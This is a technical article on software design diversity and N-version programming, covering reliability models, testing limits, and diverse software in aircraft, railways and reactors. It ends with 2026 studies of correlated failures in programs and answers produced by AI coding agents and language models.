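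In forced diversity, a project manager requires teams to use different methods instead of only separating them. The theoretical case for it starts from the fact that (θ_A(x) − θ_B(x))² cannot be negative, so 2θ_A(x)θ_B(x) is at most θ_A(x)² + θ_B(x)² on every input. A mixed pair's joint failure rate is therefore at most the average of the rates for two A versions and two B versions. If the manager has no reason to think that either same-method pair would be better than the other, one version of each is the best choice.

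The argument fails without that condition. If versions in B were five times as likely to fail, failing on 5% of the large-number inputs and 45% of the rounding inputs, both versions in a mixed pair would fail with probability 0.00009, slightly more often than two versions in A.

Forced diversity, in which each version is written with a different method, can help a system that fails only when every version fails. Littlewood and colleagues point out that it can harm a majority vote among three versions, even when the three methods are equally reliable. Suppose three rare conditions each occur on a different 0.05% of inputs, and each method always fails under two of them: A under the first and second, B under the second and third, and C under the first and third. Any single version fails on 0.1% of inputs, and so does a vote among three versions written with the same method. With one version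 from each method, two of the three fail under every condition, so the vote fails on 0.15% of inputs.

Negative covariance is possible in practice, but there is little evidence for it. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation when they treated Knight and Leveson's two universities as two methods, and a negative one in a contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. Managers also rarely know the difficulty functions of the methods they choose between. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Design Diversity* that engineers' experience mostly concerns which faults a method tends to produce, whereas reliability also depends on how often those faults cause failures. They argue that versions cannot be assumed to fail independently even when they use different physical measurements, such as temperature and pressure, because the same situations may be hard to handle with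 either.

Forced diversity also protects against choosing a bad method. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) starts from the fact that if a pair works whenever either version works, it can miss a reliability target only if both versions miss it. Suppose a version from method A has a 10% chance of missing the target, a version from method B has a 40% chance, and nobody knows which method is better. A pair with one version from each method has at most a 4% chance of missing the target. If each team instead picks its method by tossing a coin, each version has a 25% chance of missing, and the limit for the pair rises to 6.25%. The teams would have to pick the better method more than two thirds of the time to bring that limit below 4%.

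### What the averages leave out

Both models describe averages over all the versions that teams might have written. A customer gets one pair, whose joint failure rate can be anything from zero to the failure rate of the better version. Popov and colleagues note that in Knight and Leveson's data, 126 of the 162 pairs with one version from each university never failed together, although the average joint failure rate over all 162 was about thirty times what independence predicts.

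Both models also assume that nothing random affects both teams. In practice, teams often share tests. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) shows how this affects joint failures. Suppose 10% of new versions fail on some input, and a set of tests has an even chance of exposing the fault, which the programmers then repair. If the teams use separate, independently chosen sets, each version fails on that input after testing with probability 0.05, and both fail with probability 0.0025. If they use the same set, it misses the fault half the time, and both versions then fail with probability 0.01. The joint probability is therefore 0.005, twice as high, although each version alone still fails with probability 0.05.

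Separate tests aren't always the better choice, though. If tests are hard to write but easy to run, the teams can run both sets on both versions. This makes the versions more alike, but it removes every fault that separate testing would have removed and possibly others.

Testing two versions by comparing their outputs takes less effort, but it cannot detect a failure in which both give the same wrong answer. Popov and Littlewood show that in the worst case, where the versions give the same wrong answer whenever both fail, such testing improves each version without improving the pair.

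If one team finds an ambiguity in the specification and the manager sends every team the same clarification, the effect resembles that of a shared test. If the clarification is wrong, it can make every version fail on the inputs it concerns.

*When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extended the models to anything random that affects both teams, including deadlines and messages between them. The probability that both versions fail on a given input x is then θ_A(x)θ_B(x) plus another covariance, which measures whether the shared influence tends to make that input harder for both teams at once. In the testing example, this covariance is the extra 0.0025.

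They proved that if the two teams work in statistically identical ways, replacing a shared influence with two independent ones of the same kind never raises the expected rate of joint failure. The proof does not cover removing a shared influence without replacing it. A project that drops its shared tests, for example, makes the versions more independent but also leaves more faults in each.

Strict isolation of the teams is therefore not always best. A conversation that corrects a mistake in the specification may spread one team's view of the problem to the other and still make the pair of programs more reliable. Some shared influences make joint failures rarer. For example, once one team has chosen an algorithm, a manager could require the other to use a different one.

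### Why testing cannot confirm very low failure rates

None of these models can replace measuring a finished system. Estimating θ(x) would require many separately written versions, but a real project has only two or three.

If a system fails with probability p on each input, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 1% when n is about 4.6/p, so a tester needs about that many failure-free tests to be 99% confident that the failure probability is no higher than p.

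| Failure probability to be confirmed | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion |

Critical airliner systems are limited to one failure in a billion hours. Confirming that a system meets this limit would take 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 525,000 years. A thousand simulators running in parallel would need more than five centuries. The tests must also resemble real use, and if one reveals a fault, it is cautious to restart the count after the repair.

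An engineer who tests two versions 4,600 times each and concludes that each fails at most once in a thousand inputs can multiply those rates to get one in a million only if the versions fail independently. Otherwise, the engineer has to test the pair as a whole, which takes as many tests as showing the same failure rate for a single program. Even Knight and Leveson's million inputs were too few for the most reliable pairs. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 inputs and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in ten billion inputs, and a million tests without a joint failure cannot show whether the true rate is above or below that.

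*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that the reliability required of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. Combining other kinds of evidence, such as the rate at which debugging improves a program, models of redundancy and the use of good engineering practice, supported stronger claims, but these often still fell short of what was required by several orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (1993) that statistical methods could not establish such reliability for either ordinary or fault-tolerant software.

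In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They deny setting the fixed limit that other writers have since attributed to the 1993 paper, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests practical, so the main doubt may now be whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

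### Evidence for weaker claims

If either version is enough to keep the system safe, the pair fails no more often than its better version. This limit holds even if the versions don't fail independently, and it can be tighter when testers measure each kind of input separately. Suppose a system spends half its time in each of two modes. Version A fails once in 1,000 inputs in the first mode and once in 100,000 in the second, and version B does the reverse. Each fails about once in 2,000 inputs overall. But in each mode one version fails only once in 100,000 inputs, so the pair cannot fail more often than that.

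Testers can also record each version's failures as well as the system's. If both versions fail many times but never together, their failures are probably not strongly linked. How much this strengthens the claim depends on what the assessor believed before the tests. In *Design Diversity*, Littlewood and colleagues found that under one mathematically convenient way of expressing those beliefs, the extra records lead to exactly the same conclusion as counting system failures alone.

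For some systems, what matters is whether they ever fail during their working life. Popov and colleagues calculate that if two independent projects each have a 68% chance of producing a version that never fails in that time, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the versions never fails. This assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently, which is easier to defend than assuming that two faulty programs fail independently on each input.

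A more ambitious argument applies when a complex main program has a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. Suppose tests show that the main program fails once in 1,000 uses, and experts judge that the backup has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing any fault. Even if a faulty backup failed every time the main program did, the probability of a joint failure would be 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million.

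Multiplying is easier to justify here because a fault-free backup works correctly on hard inputs too. Varying difficulty therefore cannot link the two probabilities the way it links the failures of two faulty versions. If the backup does have a fault, the system may fail as often as once in 1,000 uses for as long as it runs, so the result does not mean that the system will fail once in ten million uses.

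The figure of one in 10,000 also needs evidence, which might come from a mathematical proof that the backup meets its specification. Such a proof would not reveal a mistake in the specification and could itself contain an error. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

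## Diverse software in aircraft, railways and reactors

Airbus put diverse software into airliners in the 1980s, while researchers were still arguing about how much it helped. Nobody could show that separately written programs fail independently, and Airbus's engineers did not assume they do. They developed each program to the strictest standard, as if it had no backup, and treated the differences between programs as extra protection.

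### Two kinds of computer in an Airbus

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical signals to the machinery that moves the rudder, elevators and other control surfaces. The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 with digital computers controlling all of these surfaces.

Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris describe Airbus's flight control computers in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*. Each computer has a command channel, which moves a surface, and a monitoring channel, which checks the command channel. The two channels run different software on hardware of basically the same design. If their results differ too much, the computer disconnects itself and a standby computer takes over. On the A340-600, four such computers can control the aircraft's pitch, and one is enough. Three would meet the safety objectives, but the fourth lets an airline take off with one out of order.

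The computers are also of two types. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) reports that on the A320 the two types have different manufacturers and processors. Each type has two channels with separate programs, so there are four programs in all.

Airbus also gives the two types of computer different jobs, which is a form of forced diversity. The primary computers on later models run elaborate functions, such as those that prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The secondary computers have fewer functions and simpler control rules, so less can go wrong in them. A programming mistake in a function that only the primary computers have cannot disable the secondary ones.

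Keeping the hardware different has become harder because there are fewer suppliers of electronic parts. Two design teams that choose components separately are increasingly likely to pick some of the same ones, so Airbus has the teams meet and agree to choose different components.

Traverse and colleagues cite two flights as proof that the second type of computer is worthwhile. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and both elevator and aileron computers overheated, because one batch contained a component with the wrong temperature range. The other type of computer took over. On an A340, an unusual failure of a single component temporarily stopped all three primary computers. Both were hardware problems, so they support having two types of computer but do not show that the different software helped.

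### One program on three processors in the Boeing 777

The Boeing 777 has three identical primary flight computers. Each contains three "lanes" that calculate the same commands on different processors, made by Intel, Motorola and AMD. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) explains that the lanes in a computer compare their outputs, and two of them can declare the third failed. The three computers also compare commands, and each sends out the middle value of the three.

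Sources disagree about whether the software for each lane was developed separately. Ashmore and colleagues write that different teams developed the program for each lane, all in Ada. But Hill (1997), in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"*, says that Boeing compiled common Ada source code for the three processors. Hill was Boeing's chief engineer for the 777's embedded software, so his account carries more weight. Pilgrim, an engineer at the company that made the computers, likewise describes one subset of Ada running on three types of processor.

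Boeing originally planned to use three languages, which Pilgrim lists as C, Ada and PLM. Hill says the company chose a single language after long study, even though the change raised its short-term costs. On the earlier 7J7 project, separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that, in Boeing's view, they lost their independence.

| Layer | Airbus | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
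| Processors | Differ between the two types of computer | Differ between the three lanes of each computer |
| Compilers or coding tools | Differ between the two types | Differ between the three lanes |
| Source code | Differs between types and between channels | The same in all nine lanes, according to Hill |
| Required functions | Differ between the two types | The same in all nine lanes |
| Backup | On the A320, mechanical control of the rudder and the horizontal stabilizer | Mainly analog units that can bypass the flight computers, and cables to two spoiler panels |

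If a compiler for the 777 mistranslates an instruction, the error affects one lane in each computer, and the other two lanes outvote it. But a wrong formula in the source code makes all nine lanes produce the same wrong command, so voting cannot detect it. The pilots would then depend on the analog units, which can take commands directly from the cockpit controls.

Different processors also cannot help when the data they receive are wrong. On 1 August 2005, a 777 flying from Australia to Malaysia went out of control for a time while on autopilot. Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, report the investigators' finding that the unit supplying motion data to the flight computers had a software anomaly that let in data from a sensor already known to be faulty.

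Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, help explain why it matters at which layer the versions differ. They sort design threats into mistakes in the overall approach, mistakes in writing the code, and defects in compilers and hardware. Differences introduced early tend to carry through to later stages. Two programs that solve a problem in different ways will also have different code, so they are less likely to trigger the same compiler bug. Different compilers, however, do not protect against a wrong algorithm. By this reasoning, Airbus's differences cover more kinds of mistake than the 777's do. But Littlewood and Strigini found no statistical evidence of how much any of these measures improves reliability, so the comparison does not show that an Airbus is safer.

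### Railways can stop

A railway interlocking prevents signals from sending two trains onto the same stretch of track. Bishop lists such systems among the early uses of diverse software. Suppose two separately written programs each decide whether a signal may turn green, and the signal stays red unless both agree. The designer then doesn't need a way to tell which program is right when they disagree. One faulty program can delay trains, but both would have to be faulty to cause a collision.

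Bishop compares this arrangement with a majority vote among three versions. If each version independently has a 10% chance of containing a fault, the probability that both versions in a pair are faulty is 1%, compared with 2.8% for at least two of three. The pair is therefore just over a third as likely to be unsafe, and it uses one fewer program.

Stopping trains when the two programs disagree causes delays. There is an 18% probability that exactly one program in the pair is faulty, and trains stop whenever the fault causes a disagreement. With three programs, the other two would outvote the faulty one and the service would continue. Any disagreement within the pair leads to a safe result, but both programs could still make the same mistake and wrongly allow a green signal.

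Some aircraft functions can also fail this way, such as the flaps on the older Airbus A310. A flap that moved by itself could be catastrophic, but losing the function only gave the crew more work. The A320's designers couldn't accept a complete loss of function, because the aircraft always needs some form of control. The command and monitoring channels in its computers work like the railway's pair, and standby computers keep the aircraft flying after a pair disconnects itself.

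This works only if the standby does not have the same problem. On Ariane 5's first flight, both inertial units shut down because they ran identical software. A rocket in flight has no safe equivalent of a railway's red signal. The inquiry chaired by Lions found that the programmers had protected similar number conversions in the same part of the code, but not the one that failed. It suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimate of the rocket's attitude instead of shutting down.

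A separately written backup might have handled the conversion differently, but the same specification would still have omitted the new rocket's trajectory and required a shutdown after any exception. The corrective measures in ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* therefore went beyond the faulty line of code to include simulating real trajectories on the units' electronics and reviewing how the rocket handled double failures.

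Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, later lost a main server and its backup in a similar way. Ashmore and colleagues explain that recent changes had exposed an old fault in the software. The main server shut down as designed, and the backup, which ran the same program, then shut down too. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

### Reactor protection and Sizewell B

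A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when it detects a dangerous condition. Since shutting down is usually safe, two systems can run in parallel, with either able to trigger a shutdown alone.

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, has a computer-based primary protection system. Its secondary system uses hard-wired magnetic logic and contains no software, so a programming mistake cannot disable both. The target for the computer system was about one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the reactor needs to shut down. This target is modest compared with the one failure in a billion flight hours that regulators allow critical airliner systems, although the units differ. It is also modest enough to test, since 46,000 realistic demands without a failure would support it with 99% confidence.

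If demands came once a year, a system that just met this target would miss one about every 10,000 years. The secondary system should make an accident rarer still, but its failure rate cannot simply be multiplied by the primary's, because the engineers might have overlooked the same dangerous condition when they specified both systems.

Bishop describes an experiment, the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. When the researchers compared the finished programs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults were in only one version, and two were in two versions.

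Follow-up tests on early versions of these programs found that their failures could be correlated even without shared mistakes. One output was "true" if any of several conditions was true, so an error in one condition had no visible effect unless all the others were false. The others were false at the same time in both programs because they received the same inputs.

For example, suppose each program gets one condition wrong on 10% of inputs, independently of the other program, and the remaining conditions are all false on 1% of inputs. Each program then visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. Both fail on 0.01%, a hundred times more often than if their visible failures were independent. Bishop notes that Knight and Leveson's missile problem contained many such "or" operations, so it may have been close to a worst case for this effect.

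The same tests also produced some strongly negative correlations. In one program a fault always produced a 1 where the answer should have been 0, while in the other a fault in a similar function always produced a 0 instead of a 1, so the two could never be wrong together.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote their report for the British nuclear industry, which was concerned about protection systems in which every channel would run software. They recommend separating the teams as the basic step, then adding any cheap measure that seems useful and has no obvious drawback. They note a general opinion that functional diversity is the most effective measure. In this approach, the channels detect the same danger in different ways, for example from temperature and from pressure.

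### When correct programs disagree

Two programs can produce different outputs even when neither contains a fault. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson named this the consistent comparison problem in 1989. It arises because computers store numbers with limited precision, so two correct ways of calculating the same quantity can give slightly different answers.

Suppose an aircraft's specification calls for a gentler descent below 100 metres. One program calculates the height as 99.999 metres and the other as 100.001. Both are accurate enough, but only the first starts the gentler descent. A voter that allows for small differences would have accepted either height, but it receives two very different elevator commands and may treat a correct program as faulty.

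Rounding does not solve this. If both programs round to the nearest hundredth, they agree on 100.00 in this example, but heights of 99.994 and 99.996 become 99.99 and 100.00. Every rounding rule has a boundary. If neighbouring heights a thousandth of a metre apart always led to the same decision, then every height from 0 to 200 metres would lead to the same decision, and there would be no threshold.

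The programs could instead vote on the height before comparing it with 100. But then each must calculate the height at that point, which limits how differently the teams can design their programs. A program that decides from air pressure without calculating a height could not take part in the vote.

The problem can occur fairly often. Suppose the aircraft descends at 2 metres per second and the programs check its height 50 times a second. The height falls by 0.04 metres between checks, and the programs disagree if 100 lies within the 0.002-metre gap between their calculated heights. This happens on about one descent in 20. The disagreement usually lasts for one check, because by the next check both programs calculate a height below 100 metres. It can last much longer if a program stores its decision, for example by staying in landing mode.

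Designers therefore tolerate brief or small disagreements. An A320 computer disconnects itself only if the difference between its channels exceeds a threshold and persists for a set time. The 777's computers exchange data to stop their calculations from drifting apart. However, with a high threshold, a real fault can last longer or move a surface further before the computer reacts.

The A330 landing at Taipei in 2020 shows that such allowances can be too small. According to the investigators' findings, as reported by Aviation Safety Network, the pilot was pressing the rudder pedals as the computers switched to the rules for steering on the ground. The channels were out of step, so their rudder commands differed by more than the threshold. Control passed from the first computer to the second, but the same check was triggering in all three. The cause was timing rather than rounding, but here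 too the comparison shut down working computers. Ashmore and colleagues write that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without another report of this kind.

### What developers may claim

Aviation rules do not specify how much reliability a second version of a program adds. Ashmore and colleagues explain that DO-178C, the standard that airliner software developers follow in practice, treats the degree of dissimilarity between programs as usually impossible to measure. Developers therefore normally count dissimilarity as additional protection beyond the standard's other requirements. DO-178C also warns that work done before the programs diverge, such as writing shared requirements, can put the same error in all of them.

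A developer whose design tolerates its own design faults may be allowed to put less effort into assuring the quality of its development. Traverse and colleagues say no clear rule otherwise requires this tolerance. Airbus chose to do both in full, tolerating design faults and assuring development quality. Ashmore and colleagues found no quantified claim for software diversity in either the A320 or the 777.

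The US Department of Defense's airworthiness handbook includes a criterion for flight technology that limits the probability of a common failure to one in a billion, unless the buyer specifies another figure. Engineers are to verify this by analysing how failures could arise and combine. The handbook gives no detailed advice on protecting software, and testing could not confirm a probability that low.

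In a 2011 guide, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a view similar to that of the aviation standard. It accepted that some form of diversity may be needed in addition to good design and quality assurance, but cautioned that versions written from the same requirements may not fail independently. In a common position revised in 2022, nuclear regulators from several countries call for developers to analyse shared software failures across every computer-based barrier against an accident. They leave the choice of methods for making programs fail differently to engineering judgement, and describe finding better scientific support for that judgement as an open research issue.

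## Program versions written by AI coding agents

Airbus could pay for several programs that do the same job, but few other developers can. NASA's experiment needed twenty teams of two programmers to write twenty versions. Language models remove much of that cost, because a developer can ask ten of them for the same program almost as easily as one. According to Shape of Code, the lower cost has led people to experiment again with N-version programming, which had been used mostly in safety-critical systems.

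Cheap versions are useful only if they fail on different inputs. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a reply to a mailing-list discussion of AI-written versions, Thomas (2026) warned that several models may share weaknesses, just as similarly taught people make the same oversights. He wanted more research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications.

### The launch-interceptor experiment with AI agents

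A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it write files, run programs and correct its own errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's anti-missile experiment with agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 models between them. Each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 combinations of agent, model and language. The agents received the original specification and 15 worked examples, but no advice about algorithms.

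As in 1986, each program had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave wrong answers.

Ron and colleagues ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Twenty-seven programs never failed, two failed on fewer than 100 inputs, 18 failed on between 100 and 1,000, and one failed on 10,469. Only six of the 27 student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with people also had much lower error rates than Knight and Leveson's, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are more reliable than professional programmers.

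Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The z statistic was 29, far above the level needed to reject independence. The dependency factor was 3.7, compared with about ten in 1986.

The two published factors are a poor guide to whether agents or students make more similar mistakes, although they seem to suggest that the agents' mistakes overlapped less. The prediction of 115 depends heavily on the worst program, which failed so often that about 85 of its failures would have coincided with another program's by chance. Without that program, independence predicts only about 31 joint failures, while at least 419 of the observed ones remain, so the factor rises above 13. Knight and Leveson's data contain a similar outlier.

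### The wrong circle

Nearly all the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program must find the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three.

The smallest circle enclosing three points is the circle through all three, unless the triangle they form has an angle greater than 90 degrees. In that case, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. For example, the points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 3, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5. If the specified radius is 4, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

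The fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. The voting results imply that 18 of the 48 programs had it, or had faults with almost the same effect. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) describes a rerun of some of the programs on new random inputs. Two programs that had failed equally often on the original inputs differed by one or two failures in most runs, so their faults were probably not identical.

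A different problem affected two conditions about angles, where the specification did not make clear whether a program should use the angle between two lines or the rest of the full turn. The choice makes no difference with exact arithmetic, but it can change the answer under the limited-precision comparison that every program had to use. This resembles the consistent comparison problem, in which the results of two reasonable calculations fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

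Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the failures involving angles better than those involving circles, because calculating the wrong circle is a mathematical error, like the faults that Knight and Leveson attributed to gaps in their students' knowledge.

### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted the inputs on which at least two members failed.

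| | Single programs | Majority votes among three |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Highest number of failures | 10,469 | 419 |

They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful even though the failures are correlated. Voting protects against an unusually bad program because the other two programs in its group can outvote it. Acceptance tests may not catch such a program, since one that fails on about 1% of inputs, like the worst one here, has roughly a one in eight chance of passing 200 random tests.

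However, the worst program accounts for 56% of all single-program failures, so including it greatly inflates the benefit of voting. Without it, single programs average about 173 failures and groups of three average about 136. Voting then removes about a fifth of the failures instead of two thirds.

Voting helps much less with the circle fault. About 38% of the programs have it, and 31% of the groups contain at least two of those programs. Each of these groups fails on 419 inputs, about as many as a single program with the fault. These groups account for almost all of the average of 131 failures per group.

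Larger groups would reduce majority failures only slowly. If the developer chose five of the 48 programs at random, a majority would still share the circle fault in about 27% of cases. If more than half of the 48 programs had contained the fault, adding versions would have made these failures more common, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

### A measure of realised gain

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. They left out problems that models found very easy or very hard. They used three prompts. One asked only for a program, another told the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt.

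Nogueira and colleagues discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests, which removed 41% of the programs. They ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem. Ten of these used ordinary inputs, and the others used edge cases, such as the largest input allowed.

Their main measure, "redundancy effectiveness", is the share of the gain expected under independence that voting actually achieves:

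realised gain = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

R_single is the proportion of individual programs that pass every test, and R_vote is the proportion of groups whose majority vote passes every test. R_independent is what R_vote would be if each program kept its own failure rate but its failures fell on tests at random.

Suppose three programs each fail one test out of 30. None is fully correct, so R_single is 0. If the failures occurred at random, the majority would be right on a given test with probability 0.9967, and on all 30 with probability 0.9967³⁰, or about 0.91. If the majority vote were fully correct for only 39% of such groups, the realised gain would be 0.39/0.91, or about 0.43.

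Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five, less than half the improvement there would have been if the programs had failed independently.

| How the versions were chosen | Realised gain, three versions | Realised gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
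| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two prompting strategies | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The choice of models made the largest difference. The best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. For one pair of weak models, voting among five versions made the results worse.

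No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable pairing, groups combining GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. This resembles the older argument about whether to pay for several ordinary versions or one good one. Here the developer could do best by using the strongest model alone, provided that testing could identify it.

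### Different failures from the same mistake

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs for 15 of the problems. One problem was to determine whether values on a grid were connected, which depends on their arrangement. The 34 partly correct programs for this problem failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values were.

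On other problems, the test results made the shared mistake obvious. Many programs repeated a step K times when a short calculation would have given the answer, so they ran out of time when K was large. Of the 254 programs with this fault, 209 came from four models, and none came from the strongest ones.

On edge cases, 72% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with about 66% on ordinary inputs. Backup versions are therefore less independent on unusual inputs, which is where a developer is most likely to want them.

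### Changing the model, language or prompt

Ron and colleagues found less benefit from diversity than Nogueira and colleagues did. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs written in different languages, 65% of pairs from the same agent, and 55% of pairs from different agents. Changing the agent may help a little, but most agents used only one company's models, so the effect of the agent cannot be separated from that of the model. Ron and colleagues did not test different prompting strategies.

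The two results differ partly because one is averaged over many problems. If a misconception is common among models, as with the circle, changing the language does not remove it. The 224 problems include such cases, but also others in which the models make different mistakes.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, report much larger benefits from changing the programming language. They used 14 models and three contest problems, and counted a pair of programs as failing only if both failed. On one problem, when single programs failed about once in 20,000 tests on average, pairs with one C++ and one Java program failed about 44,000 times less often. Pairs drawn from all the AI-written programs failed about 4,800 times less often.

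These ratios are less impressive than they look, because most programs in such reliable pools never fail. Suppose 1% of programs are faulty and all the faulty ones fail on the same inputs. A random pair still fails only a hundredth as often as a single program, because the two are rarely both faulty. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining type of fault can inflate the ratios. The results also don't carry over directly to a vote among three programs, which needs two of them to be correct instead of one.

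Almeida and colleagues got their most promising result by pairing AI-written programs with programs that people had submitted to a contest website years earlier. On one problem, these mixed pairs failed about 407 times less often than single programs, compared with 212 times for pairs of human-written programs and 119 for pairs of AI-written ones. In some groups of programs on another problem, mixed pairs failed less often than they would have if their failures were independent, which is rare evidence of the negative correlation that Littlewood and Miller thought possible.

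People and models had difficulty with different inputs. On each of 3,725 tests for that second problem, about 43% of human-written programs failed, but only about 2.5% of programs from commercial models did. The human-written programs date from before language models were common, so programmers who now use AI to write code may not provide the same diversity.

*Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs* (Campos, 2026) presents Campos's work with Nogueira and work with Almeida as two parts of one research programme. The two parts are therefore not fully separate evidence, although they use different problems and measures.

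### Small tasks and older models

All three experiments used short, self-contained programs. Ron and colleagues used only one specification and ran each combination once, so another run might have produced different faults. The failure counts also depend on the test inputs. Shape of Code found that new random inputs of the same kind changed the counts by up to about 10–20%, and that changing the distribution of inputs had a much larger effect.

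Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems should favour independence because the problems are clearly specified. Large systems have vaguer requirements, which several agents might misread in the same way. But large systems also leave more room for different designs, as critics of Knight and Leveson's experiment pointed out. Neither experiment settles which effect matters more.

Developers have since released stronger models, and Nogueira and colleagues had already left out the largest ones available to them. In their data, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but programs generated repeatedly by the same strong model still tended to fail together. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may still be correlated. As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a repeat of either experiment with newer models.

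### Rewriting the agreement software itself

Replicas in Byzantine fault-tolerant systems often share the same agreement software, and some researchers are already using language models to diversify these systems. In *PatchyBFT*, Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026) had models rewrite individual functions in existing implementations of PBFT, HotStuff and the crash-tolerant protocol Raft. The rewrites changed up to 65% of the code, and the researchers tested whether the new functions still behaved like the old ones.

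Rewriting a program can remove a fault as well as copy it. In one trial, a model fixed an unpublished bug that let a faulty replica impersonate other replicas, although nobody had told the model about the bug.

Vogel and colleagues also check that the rewritten source code and the compiled programs differ from the originals. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether different models can write code with fully independent faults. A difference in code is weak evidence of independence, since Nogueira and colleagues' grid programs failed in many different ways but still shared the same mistake.

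## How much voting among language models gains

Developers use majority votes among language models to answer questions, check facts and choose the better of two texts, as well as to write programs. If each model were right more than half the time and the models erred independently, the majority of a large enough group would almost never be wrong.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. The vote often missed the right answer because, on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

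The models also differed widely in accuracy. The weakest was right only 57.7% of the time, and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. But this inequality alone doesn't explain the result, because 15 models with these accuracies and independent errors would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. A few of the shared failures came from faulty questions. Some depended on a document the researchers had not supplied, and one answer option contained a misprint.

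### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers have to separate shared mistakes from shared correct answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

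Comparing models' shared errors with random picking is a weak test, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by measuring how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. Pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than chance would predict.

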